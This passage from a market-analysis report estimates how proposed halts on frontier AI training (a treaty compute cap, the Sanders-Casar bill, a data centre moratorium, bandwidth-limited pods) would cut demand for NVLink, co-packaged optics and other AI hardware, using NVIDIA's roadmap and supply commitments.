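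The past cases therefore support the earlier estimate for links inside a rack. NVLink grew by 22% to 33% a year, depending on the starting date, before large language models became dominant, and serving is now a much larger market than all of AI was then. But the same cases make multi-rack optical domains and CPO look more exposed to a halt than frontier training's share of spending suggests, because customers turned down both when cheaper links were good enough, even while frontier training was expanding.

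## How to specify a halt and work out the demand it removes

How much a halt would reduce demand for links depends on what the halt forbids. A ban on the largest training runs would leave most buyers of NVL72 racks in business, while a ban on building data centres would stop nearly all purchases without making any training illegal. None of the proposals below is in force, but many of their terms are specific enough to work out what buyers would still need.

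### A cap on each training run

The simplest halt caps the computation used to train any one model and does not restrict running models for users. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty with such a cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could lead to human extinction.

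The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would cap further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10²³, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning would count as training, but companies could keep serving existing models.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long one Blackwell NVL72 would take to reach each limit at 1,048 teraflops per chip, the speed NVIDIA measured when training DeepSeek-V3. It also includes the threshold in a US bill, which is explained in the next part.

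| Limit | Operations | Time on one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 1.5 days |
| Treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 15 days |
| Treaty: ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| US bill: "advanced" AI | 10²⁵ | 4 years |

Under the treaty, ten racks could finish the largest legal run in about 15 days. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest legal run would take 100 racks about 15 days, or 1,000 racks a day and a half. A cap therefore removes the main reason to connect thousands of racks, but it reduces demand for NVLink inside each rack much less.

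A cap alone would also allow considerable progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations in two years would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁵ today. Companies could still run small experiments and keep releasing better models, which would help demand for serving grow.

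For this reason the treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, and monitored runs could use only approved techniques. The draft counts parallelism strategies among the methods used to create frontier models, so new ways to split a model across chips might need approval too.

The limit on existing models leaves some room for reinforcement learning. At six operations per active parameter per token, 10²³ operations are enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 450 billion tokens. If regulators count only the operations used to update the parameters, developers could generate answers with additional computation beyond the 10²³ operations.

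### The Sanders-Casar pause

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

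It is less clear whether the bill would stop companies from serving their existing models. It separately bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six characteristics, which include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

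Reason's article argues against the bill, so it favours a broad reading. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI. The choice of reading greatly changes the effect on demand for links. On the narrow reading, the pause works like a cap on training at 10²⁵ operations, with no limit on serving. On the broad reading, companies would have to withdraw their strongest models, which are the most likely to need a large scale-up domain. Many of the smaller models left on the market would run well on eight-chip servers, so the NVL72 would lose many of the customers who now justify it.

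The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The ban would mainly affect the racks on which laboratories run models to do their own research. Those racks do the same kind of work as racks that serve users, so the ban would remove some demand for links inside a rack as well as demand for training clusters.

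### Limits on capability and its growth

Other proposals limit what a model can do or how quickly models improve, rather than the size of a training run. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

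The choice of metric for a halt could affect which links laboratories buy. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Generating answers for reinforcement learning needs little traffic between racks, so demand could shift from scale-out optics to NVLink without falling overall.

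The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. That would give companies time to finish large training runs and adjust their orders.

Some calls for a slowdown would hardly reduce demand. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow development. Dean Ball, who signed it, says in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the slowdown would be temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research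 nonprofit, proposes a far slower pace, with superintelligence delayed until 2040.

Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, reports that Jakub Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Nobody can forecast link sales from such a plan without a number for the permitted rate of progress.

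### Limits on clusters and construction

The treaty would also restrict groups of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if more than 25 Gb/s of bandwidth connects their servers, or if they work on the same job.

A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so even a standard eight-chip B200 server would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues give the GB200 NVL72 as another example. Their treaty would still let companies buy such racks for serving, as long as inspectors could check how they were used. But countries outside the treaty could not have them, so suppliers would lose all sales of these racks to those countries.

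The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, would have a much larger effect on purchases. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills and several other matters. Its definition of an AI data centre covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that either use liquid cooling or provide at least 20 kW for a single rack. A Blackwell NVL72 rack exceeds that threshold, with a power budget of 120 kW.

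Under this bill, a company could legally keep training frontier models on the clusters it has, but it couldn't add racks for training or serving. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware, including networking equipment, for AI use in any country without comparable laws, so American suppliers would lose most of their foreign sales too. Replacing a failed part might still be legal, depending on what counts as upgrading.

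### Limits on the links themselves

Regulators could also restrict the network so that chips can serve models but not train large ones together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the same institute suggest dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. Links inside a pod could be fast, but each pod could exchange data with the outside at only about 1 Mb/s. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing anyone's code or models.

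The idea works because serving sends words across the boundary, while training sends corrections to the whole model. Scher and Thiergart base their limit on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters:

1. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up about 810 GB. In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod would send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way.
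2. A pod that serves the same model needs at most about 85 KB/s for text, which is 1.5 million times less.
3. Better training methods could narrow the gap. If pods exchanged gradients 100 times less often and compressed them 100-fold, they would need only 13.1 MB/s.
4. A limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, would still make training of that kind about 100 times slower, and it leaves enough room for text.

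Pipeline parallelism sends less data, so it is harder to prevent by limiting bandwidth. In the paper's example, it could process only 12.5 tokens per second through such a connection, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama's training ran about 2,000 times faster than the compressed rate.

Under the limit, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that briefly restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could use that time to exchange gradients, but each would have taken about 28,000 training steps alone since the last exchange, while the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps.

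DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s despite their slower NVLink. The pod limit of 1 Mb/s is far stricter, but it restricts the scale-out network and leaves NVLink at full speed. The 72 accelerators in a Vera Rubin rack have 115 Tb/s of scale-out capacity, roughly a hundred million times that limit. There would be no reason to put CPO, or any other fast optics, between pods.

The limit would affect scale-up links by capping the size of the domain. An NVL72 fits in a pod of 128 chips, but an NVL576 and Google's full 1,152-chip serving system do not. The rule would also keep the largest models off NVIDIA's Groq racks, where they need far more than 128 chips. Links within a pod could become more valuable, however, because operators would have nowhere else to send urgent traffic. Some might want to replace their 72-chip domains with 128-chip ones.

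The size of the largest legal scale-up domain depends on how regulators define a pod. A pod of 128 H100s has about the same arithmetic speed as 56 B200s, and 128 GB200s could complete a 10²⁴-operation run in under three months. To prevent that, regulators would have to reduce the number of chips allowed per pod as chips became faster, so the largest legal scale-up domain would shrink with each generation. Scher and Thiergart also mention pods of only four chips, which would make it hard to serve very large models.

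The proposal has several weaknesses. A hidden radio link could carry enough data for distributed training, so each pod might need a metal enclosure. Images and video may exceed the limit even in honest use. A government could also quickly undo the restriction by changing the network equipment, whereas an earlier proposal by Kulp and colleagues would build the limits into chips at the factory. If companies spent most of their training budget on generating data, pods could do much of that work alone.

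### From installed racks to purchases

Racks that a halt makes idle can do other work, so they compete with new racks. The share of orders that suppliers lose therefore differs from the share of computing that the halt makes idle.

Suppose the industry has 100 units of equipment installed, 60 for serving and 40 for training, and both uses double every year. Without a halt, it needs 200 units after one year and 400 after two, so it buys 100 in the first year and 200 in the second.

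Suppose a halt ends all training, and the 40 units move to serving. Serving needs 120 units after one year, and the industry already has 100, so it buys only 20. In the second year serving grows from 120 to 240, so the industry buys 120. Purchases are 80% lower in the first year and 40% lower in the second than without a halt, although training would have used 40% of the equipment in both years.

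If *f* is the share of installed equipment that the halt frees, and demand for the rest keeps growing at a yearly rate *g*, then

**fall in first-year purchases = *f* × (1 + *g*) ÷ *g***

as long as the result is below 100%. From the second year the fall is just *f*. With yearly doubling, *g* is 1 and the first-year fall is twice the freed share.

A halt on frontier training alone would free less equipment. In the earlier example of how computing is divided, training and research used 25% of installed equipment. If half of that is frontier work, *f* is 12.5%, so purchases fall by 25% in the first year and 12.5% in the second.

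These results assume that serving grows as quickly as before. Without new models, serving may grow more slowly, because part of today's growth comes from models that can do things the old ones couldn't. The next table repeats the 60/40 example with slower growth after the halt.

| Growth in serving | Bought in year 1 | Bought in year 2 | Bought in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, all uses double | 100 | 200 | 400 |
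| 100% a year after the halt | 20 | 120 | 240 |
| 50% a year | 0 | 35 | 68 |
| 25% a year | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Serving has to grow by more than 67% in the first year before anyone needs a new rack. Replacements would add little demand at first, because if the stock has doubled every year, only about 3% of it is more than five years old.

Slower growth in serving can matter more than the loss of training. When a halt frees only 12.5% of the equipment, first-year purchases are 75 units if the other uses keep doubling, but 31 if their growth slows to 50%. Of the 69 units lost in the second case, 25 come from the freed racks and 44 from slower growth. A forecaster should therefore spend more effort on how users would respond to a year without better models than on training's exact share of the equipment.

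A limit that only slows training reduces demand much less than a halt does. In the 60/40 example, if training grows by 50% a year while serving doubles, the industry buys 80 units in the first year and 150 in the second.

Demand for optics between racks would fall further than demand for racks. Suppose a training rack needs one unit of optical capacity and a serving rack needs a quarter of a unit. The original 40 training racks and 60 serving racks then have 40 + 15 = 55 units. After training ends, the 120 serving racks in the first year need 30 units, and the 240 in the second year need 60. The industry would therefore buy no optics in the first year and five units in the second, compared with 55 and 110 without a halt. If companies gave every rack the same network to keep it suitable for any job, demand for optics would fall by the same proportion as demand for racks.

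### What could keep orders up

Lower prices for serving might fill the idle racks. In the 60/40 example, serving capacity rises by two thirds as soon as training stops. If use grows in inverse proportion to price, a 40% price cut would fill that capacity. If use responds more strongly, a smaller cut would be enough. But low prices also make new racks harder to pay for, so orders would not return until prices recovered, even if the existing racks were full.

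Companies might also buy ahead of a restart. In the same example, training would have added 40 units in the first year. If companies still bought half of those to prepare, total purchases would be 40 units instead of 20. They would have the most reason to do this under the Altman-Brockman proposal, where a laboratory that shows adequate safeguards can go on to the next level. Under the Sanders-Casar pause, nobody would know when the new department would be ready. Because NVIDIA plans a new system every year, racks bought early in a two-year pause could be two generations old at the restart. Companies might be wiser to reserve electricity and buildings and order the racks later.

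The demand removed also depends on how widely the halt applies. If one company stopped alone, its rivals could take over its orders. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favouring a slowdown if others joined in.

A halt in one country has the same weakness. Suppose three quarters of the equipment in the 60/40 example is in a country that stops training. Purchases there fall from 75 units to 15, while the rest of the world still buys 25, so the total is 40 instead of 20. The total would be higher if companies moved their training abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Some of the remaining demand would go to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which uses pluggable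 optics, and that part would add little to demand for NVLink or CPO.

A complete halt would be hard to enforce. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that building superintelligence gets cheaper each year, that more groups are trying to do it, and that stopping them would require something like global surveillance. They were running OpenAI, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but Scher and colleagues also think a halt has to cover every country. A partial halt is therefore more likely, and it would leave more demand for links than a complete one.

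### Demand left under each kind of halt

The next table puts these estimates together. The percentages assume that frontier training uses 12.5% of installed equipment, that the halt covers all major buyers, and that nobody buys ahead. The other entries are judgements.

| Kind of halt | Demand left for scale-up links | Demand left for optics between racks |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁵ operations per run, serving free | 75% in year 1 and 88% in year 2 if other uses keep doubling; about a third if their growth halves | Much less, since 100 racks are enough for the largest legal run |
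| Sanders-Casar pause, narrow reading | As above, plus some buying ahead | As above |
| Sanders-Casar pause, broad reading | Little beyond eight-chip servers | Very little |
| Limits on capability growth | Most, perhaps with more for reinforcement learning | Most, unless the limit favours work inside a rack |
| Draft treaty | Serving by member countries, in monitored sites | Very little, since one rack can do the largest legal run |
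| Pods of 128 chips with 1 Mb/s between them | Strong for domains that fit in a pod, none for larger ones | Almost none |
| Data centre moratorium with export ban | Almost none for American suppliers | Almost none for American suppliers |

The cap and the narrow reading of the pause are the best tests of the claim because they stop frontier training without restricting other uses. A moratorium on construction would cut orders for accelerators, memory and links together, so the resulting fall in link sales would not show how much those sales depend on frontier training.

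## How to estimate when the gains would stop, and whether others would stop sooner

Orders for links could fall within months of a halt, but better links would keep reaching customers for longer, because engineers start work on a new link years before it goes on sale. Most of what NVIDIA plans to sell in 2027 and 2028 is already somewhere between design and production. To estimate when the gains would stop, an analyst needs to know how far along each product is, how much of its funding is already committed, and when the next generation would need a new spending decision.

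### NVIDIA's roadmap in December 2026

NVIDIA's plans run through Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). The systems in the table come from a March 2026 list by Patel and colleagues, which mixes NVIDIA's announcements with their own estimates.

| System | Accelerators in the domain | Scale-up links | Status |
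|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, in one rack | Copper | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 72, in one rack | Copper | In development for 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144, in one rack | Copper | Prototype shown, in development for 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL288 | 288, in two racks | Copper | Analysts' estimate |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576, in eight racks | Copper inside racks, CPO between them | Announced, probably in low volume for tests |
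| Feynman NVL72 and NVL144 | 72 or 144, in one rack | Copper | Analysts' estimate for 2028 |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152, in eight racks | CPO between racks, accounts differ on the inside | Announced for 2028 |

NVIDIA has changed what it means by NVL576. In 2025 the name referred to a single rack, called Kyber, and counted dies. Lockwood describes a prototype with 72 compute blades, each with eight dies in two packages, which makes 576 dies but 144 accelerators. The 2026 version of Kyber also has 144 accelerators, four in each of 36 blades, and is now called NVL144. Today's NVL576 is eight racks of 72 accelerators each. The largest domain therefore quadrupled between the two roadmaps, from 144 accelerators to 576, although its name stayed the same. Lockwood also thought the new Kyber had lost half its GPU density, so each package may contain less silicon than NVIDIA first planned.

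Sources differ on how much copper Feynman will keep. Patel and colleagues expect copper to connect each accelerator to the switches in its rack, with CPO used only between racks. An NVIDIA blog post about "rack-to-rack" optical links supports this view. But Jensen Huang told financial analysts that NVL1152 would be "all CPO". Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) forecasts optics on the accelerator's package, leading eventually to all-optical domains of about 2,304 accelerators.

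This greatly changes the volume of optics needed. If two layers of switches connect the accelerators at Rubin's link speed without a bottleneck, the links between the layers need nine optical engines per accelerator, or about 10,400 for each NVL1152. Replacing the copper inside the racks with optics as well would double that number. Patel and colleagues think the NVL1152 plan is very likely to change before 2028.

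Feynman may also add less bandwidth than Rubin did. Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA can't double the speed of its electrical lanes again in time, and they find Feynman's bandwidth underwhelming as a result. The first section set the threshold for a stall at 21% growth a year. To stay above it, NVLink needs to go from 3.6 TB/s per accelerator in 2026 to about 5.3 TB/s by 2028. If Feynman misses that mark, links will have stalled because of the physics of copper, not because of a halt that began in 2027.

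### Other companies' plans

Rival roadmaps are less detailed. AMD has said it will release MI500 accelerators in 2027, although its Helios rack has yet to reach high volume. Amazon has said that Trainium4, its future AI chip, will support NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's programme for connecting other companies' chips to NVLink. That would give NVLink a large customer that could use it without buying NVIDIA's accelerators. Broadcom said in 2025 that it was developing CPO with lanes of 400 Gb/s, twice the speed of the generation it was then introducing.

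NVIDIA is also a founding member of an industry group that launched the Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI) standard in March 2026. According to Counterpoint Research, the standard covers the electrical connections, the packaging and the light, with four colours per fibre in the first version and eight in the second. Each company can still run its own protocol over the parts, and NVIDIA would run NVLink. A supplier that can sell the same optical part to several chip makers needs fewer orders from each, which makes the part easier to keep in production after a halt. The specification would survive a halt, but it would be useful only if companies still ordered the parts.

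### From design to volume

Several recent products show how long the steps take:

- NVIDIA showed its first CPO switches in March 2025, and the Ethernet version was in full production by August 2026, 17 months later.
- It showed the first Kyber prototype in March 2025, had redesigned the blades a year later, and plans to sell the rack in 2027.
- It described Feynman in some detail in March 2026, about two years before the first systems are due.
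- Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, makes substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip package to the circuit board. In November 2026 it agreed to expand its capacity for NVIDIA more than 3.5-fold. NVIDIA expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the full extra capacity to be available in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the agreement.

The first three intervals start at a public announcement, so they leave out earlier design work. A design can also fail late. Groq never sold its second chip because the links between chips couldn't reach their planned speed of 112 Gb/s, according to Patel and colleagues. But Groq's third chip was far enough along when NVIDIA licensed the technology that NVIDIA had a complete system concept in less than four months.

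The last step, from delivery to use, is now short. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell racks. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov, or about 19% of NVIDIA's data centre revenue.

With lead times of around two years, a decision in early 2027 to stop developing new links would mostly affect products due in 2029 or later. Feynman would be about halfway through development. When a company decides whether to finish a half-developed product, it should weigh only the remaining cost against the profit it expects from finishing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new generation of links costs $3 billion to develop and NVIDIA has spent $2 billion when the halt begins. At a gross margin of 75%, spending the last $1 billion pays off if the new links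 bring in more than about $1.3 billion in sales beyond what the old ones would have earned. A generation that hasn't been started would need $4 billion in extra sales to cover its full cost. If the halt cuts the expected extra sales from $10 billion to $2 billion, it makes sense to finish the first generation but not to start the second. The same reasoning applies to any product with a high development cost, so new products would keep arriving for a while after the halt and then stop.

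### What NVIDIA has committed to buy

Shilov reported in November 2026 that NVIDIA's commitments had grown to $390 billion and its total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Both are press figures that need checking against the company's filing for the quarter to October. In its filing for the quarter to July, which is a firmer source, NVIDIA reports $279 billion of commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. NVIDIA's fiscal years end in late January, so its fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027.

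| Period | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 (to January 2028) | $87 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 (to January 2029) | $88 billion |
| Later | $12 billion |

Kress has told investors that the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade, but only 4% of the July total falls after January 2029. The committed money therefore covers about the same period as the designs in hand.

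The July figure relates primarily to memory rather than links, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. NVIDIA's agreements with optical suppliers are small in comparison. Counterpoint Research puts the Lumentum agreement at $2 billion, less than 1% of the July total. NVIDIA also has multi-year agreements with Coherent and Corning, and is working with Marvell on silicon photonics, which means building optical parts on silicon chips. Such agreements help suppliers pay for research and factories, but they don't oblige any cloud company to buy an optical domain.

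According to its filing, NVIDIA can cancel, reschedule or adjust some supply agreements before it places firm orders, possibly at a cost, but it doesn't disclose how much of the $279 billion these agreements cover. It has already paid for its investments in suppliers and couldn't easily get the money back.

Whether NVIDIA would want to cancel depends on how far demand falls. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion if the last quarter matches the $130 billion forecast that Blackwood reports. Kerravala gives the company's outlook for the following year as 75% growth, which would bring revenue to about $740 billion and the cost of the products to about $185 billion. In the previous section's milder case, a halt reduces first-year purchases to 75% of what they would otherwise have been. NVIDIA would then need about $139 billion of supplies and would use everything it has ordered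 for the year. In the harsher case, where the growth of other uses also slows to 50%, purchases fall to 31%, and NVIDIA would need only about $57 billion of the $87 billion of supplies it would have committed to buy. The $30 billion surplus would be larger if the $390 billion figure is right.

The closest precedent, though much smaller, is the $4.5 billion charge NVIDIA took in the quarter to April 2025 for surplus stock and purchase obligations, after US export rules stopped its sales of the H20, a chip it had made for China. The H20 had no other market, whereas memory and packaging for a Rubin rack can go into a rack for another customer. Kress made this argument in August, according to Fortune (2026). It is a good argument if one laboratory cuts its orders, but weaker if a halt makes every frontier laboratory do so at once.

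Customers' commitments run later than NVIDIA's own but are less certain. Amazon's purchase of 2 million more GPUs runs until about July 2028, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will use for 20 years, and it expects each generation of hardware there to include about 1.5 million GPUs. But each guarantee generally takes effect only when a lease begins, and the first of nine buildings is due in fiscal 2029. A halt in early 2027 would leave plenty of time to delay the site or to fill it with racks for serving instead of a network for training.

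### A halt that begins in February 2027

Suppose all major buyers stop training runs above 10²⁵ operations in February 2027, serving remains unrestricted, and nobody knows when the halt will end. The timeline below assumes that serving keeps growing fairly quickly.

| Year | Copper inside a rack | Domains beyond a rack | Optics for very large scale-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Vera Rubin continues, Rubin Ultra NVL72 and NVL144 arrive | A few NVL576 test systems | CPO switches with firm orders ship, new orders fall |
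| 2028 | Feynman NVL72 and NVL144 arrive, in smaller numbers than planned | NVL1152 becomes a demonstration or a niche product | The next speed arrives late or in low volume |
| 2029 | Refinements of Feynman | No successor in development | Mostly cheaper versions of existing parts |
| 2030 | A new generation, if serving has grown enough to pay for it | Nothing new | A new generation, if ordinary cloud services need it |

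Copper inside the rack would change least. The Rubin Ultra racks are too far along to abandon, and their main customers are companies that serve models. The 144-accelerator rack is more doubtful than the 72-accelerator one, because serving tests so far show little benefit from spreading experts over more than 32 chips. Customers may still buy it if NVIDIA puts its best accelerators in it first.

The halt would hardly affect 2027 shipments of domains larger than a rack, because NVIDIA was probably going to build only a few NVL576 systems. Its main effect would come in 2028, when NVL1152 is supposed to turn that experiment into a regular product. NVIDIA could still legally test NVL1152, since the 100 racks in the earlier example of the largest legal run contain about as many accelerators as six NVL1152 systems. But optical-engine factories need customers for thousands of systems, far more than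 the few a test requires. Two later steps would probably not begin: the all-optical domains of 2,304 accelerators and, if Feynman ships with copper inside the rack, optics on the accelerator's package.

Orders for very large scale-out networks would fall first. At the speed NVIDIA has measured for Blackwell, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 26 hours, so a laboratory obeying the cap would have little reason to connect that many for one job. Buyers could also get the same switches without co-packaged optics, since NVIDIA (2026) offers its Spectrum-6 systems with either pluggable or co-packaged optics. Counterpoint Research expects later Feynman racks to move to 3.2 Tb/s scale-out links and 204.8 Tb/s switches, twice the speed of the first ones. Serving sites could use that speed too, but would need it less urgently.

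NVIDIA plans to use the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches. This could soften the effect of a halt, because sales of one kind of switch would keep the production line open for the others. It could also make the effect worse, because the NVLink switches were going to supply most of the volume, and without them each optical engine for a scale-out switch would carry more of the fixed cost.

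The date of the stall depends on whether one measures the best product or the products most customers buy. If NVIDIA installs two NVL1152 systems in its own laboratory in 2028, the record for domain size rises from 72 to 1,152, although nearly every customer still has a copper rack. A more useful rule is to count a domain size only once systems of that size account for, say, a tenth of the accelerators NVIDIA ships in a year. By that rule, domain size would double to 144 in 2027 or 2028 and then probably stop growing, but a halt would not affect NVLink's bandwidth until about 2030, when the generation after Feynman is due.

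A short halt might have no visible effect, because companies would keep their engineers and wait. NVIDIA has $25 billion of data centre leases that have not yet begun, with terms of up to 20 years. It will use them mainly to design and test chips, networking products and systems. It is therefore planning for a large development effort well beyond 2028, though a halt could change what the engineers work on.

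### Four tests for other sources of gains

Interconnect could stall and still not be the first to do so. AI hardware also improves through smaller transistors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory beside the accelerator), advanced packaging, number formats with fewer bits, and better software. Four tests help to compare them with links:

1. Who would still buy the next generation if frontier training stopped?
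2. How many finished designs are waiting to ship?
3. Do developers need very large training runs to prove that an improvement works?
4. How much does the next generation cost before anyone has sold a single unit?

The first and last tests are best considered together, because a technology with high fixed costs can survive a halt if it has many other buyers, and one with few other buyers can survive if it is cheap to improve.

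Smaller transistors have the most buyers, because phones, computers and ordinary servers all use them, and nobody needs a training run to prove that they work. They also have the highest fixed costs, since a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars. They bring steady but modest gains. When Groq moved its chip from a 14-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one, on-chip memory rose from 230 to 500 MB and 8-bit speed from 750 to 1,200 trillion operations per second. Patel and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to the process. A halt would remove some of the money that chip manufacturers now get from AI companies, but they could slow down without stopping. AI companies are also still waiting for more chips of the current generation, because limited capacity at TSMC's 3-nanometre process caps how many accelerators the industry can make.

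HBM resembles interconnect more closely, because it too goes almost entirely into AI accelerators, and demand from phones would not replace what was lost. But HBM would be in a better position than interconnect after a halt. Companies that serve models would still want faster memory because it speeds up decode, and NVIDIA has already committed to buy large amounts of memory through January 2029. Memory bandwidth per NVIDIA accelerator rose 66% a year, from 8 TB/s with Blackwell in 2024 to 22 TB/s with Rubin in 2026.

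Memory capacity, by contrast, grew 55% a year from the H100 (80 GB) to the GB200 (192 GB), but only 22% a year from the GB200 to Rubin (288 GB). The second rate is less than half the first, so by the definition used for links, capacity per accelerator has already stalled without any halt. An analyst could easily make memory appear to stall before or after interconnect by choosing a different measure.

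Advanced packaging joins several dies and memory stacks into one accelerator, and every buyer needs it, whatever the chips are for. NVIDIA is expanding capacity with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL for current and next-generation products. The next large step is 3D stacking, which Counterpoint Research expects in Feynman. 3D stacking doesn't depend on large training runs, but the factories are expensive and the largest packages have few customers outside AI. Packaging improvements would probably slow down at about the same time as those in copper links inside the rack, since both follow the release schedule for new accelerators.

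Number formats are much easier to change. NVIDIA is adding its four-bit format to Groq's chip in what Patel and colleagues call a minor refresh, although even that requires sending a new design to the factory. For serving, engineers can test a format on existing models. For training, they need evidence that errors don't build up over a long run, and a cap would limit the size of the runs they could test. The greater problem is that few bits are left to remove. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of arithmetic at best, and the next halving would leave two bits, which can represent only four values. Gains from smaller formats could therefore run out around 2028 with or without a halt.

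Software has the lowest fixed costs and needs no factory. Speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead, usually adds 1.5 to 2 tokens to each decode step, according to Patel and colleagues. Engineers can develop methods like this on a few racks. A halt would end work on running one training job across a hundred thousand accelerators, but laboratories would probably move the engineers who do that work to serving. Software can even make up for slower links, as it did for DeepSeek.

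### Which would stall first

The next table applies the tests to a cap on training that leaves serving unrestricted. Each date is a judgement of the first year in which the rate of improvement would probably fall below half its earlier trend. The halt would be the cause, except where a technical reason is noted.

| Source of gains | Buyers without frontier training | Designs in hand | Need for large runs | Fixed cost | Likely stall |
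|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains beyond a rack | Few | One test system, one announced product | Some | High | 2028 |
| Optics for very large scale-out networks | Some | Switches in production | High | High, shared with NVLink | 2028 |
| Low-precision formats | Many | Four-bit formats in use | High for training, low for serving | Low | About 2028, for technical reasons |
| Copper inside a rack | Many | Through 2028 | Low | Moderate | About 2030, or 2028 if lanes don't get faster |
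| Advanced packaging | Many | Through 2028 | None | High | About 2030 |
| Memory bandwidth | Many | Supplies committed to January 2029 | None | High | After 2030 |
| Smaller transistors | Most, including phones | Several years' worth | None | Highest | After 2030 |
| Software | Everyone | New versions all the time | Low for serving | Low | Last, if at all |

A halt is therefore most likely to stall domains larger than a rack and optics for very large networks first. Both fail or nearly fail the first test, and both have high fixed costs that nobody has yet recovered through large sales. It is uncertain which of the two would stall sooner. Scale-out optics would lose orders sooner, but it has products on the market and some buyers who would stay. Large domains would lose fewer orders because they have hardly any, but their progress depends on one product that NVIDIA could still reduce to a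 demonstration.

Copper inside the rack belongs with packaging, and it has a protection against stalling that the other parts of interconnect lack. If arithmetic and memory keep improving while NVLink stays the same, the chips in each rack spend a growing share of their time waiting for data, as in the earlier training example. Each year of delay would therefore make the next link more valuable to the companies still in the market, and eventually one of them would pay for it. This would help large domains less, because serving can usually stay inside a rack.

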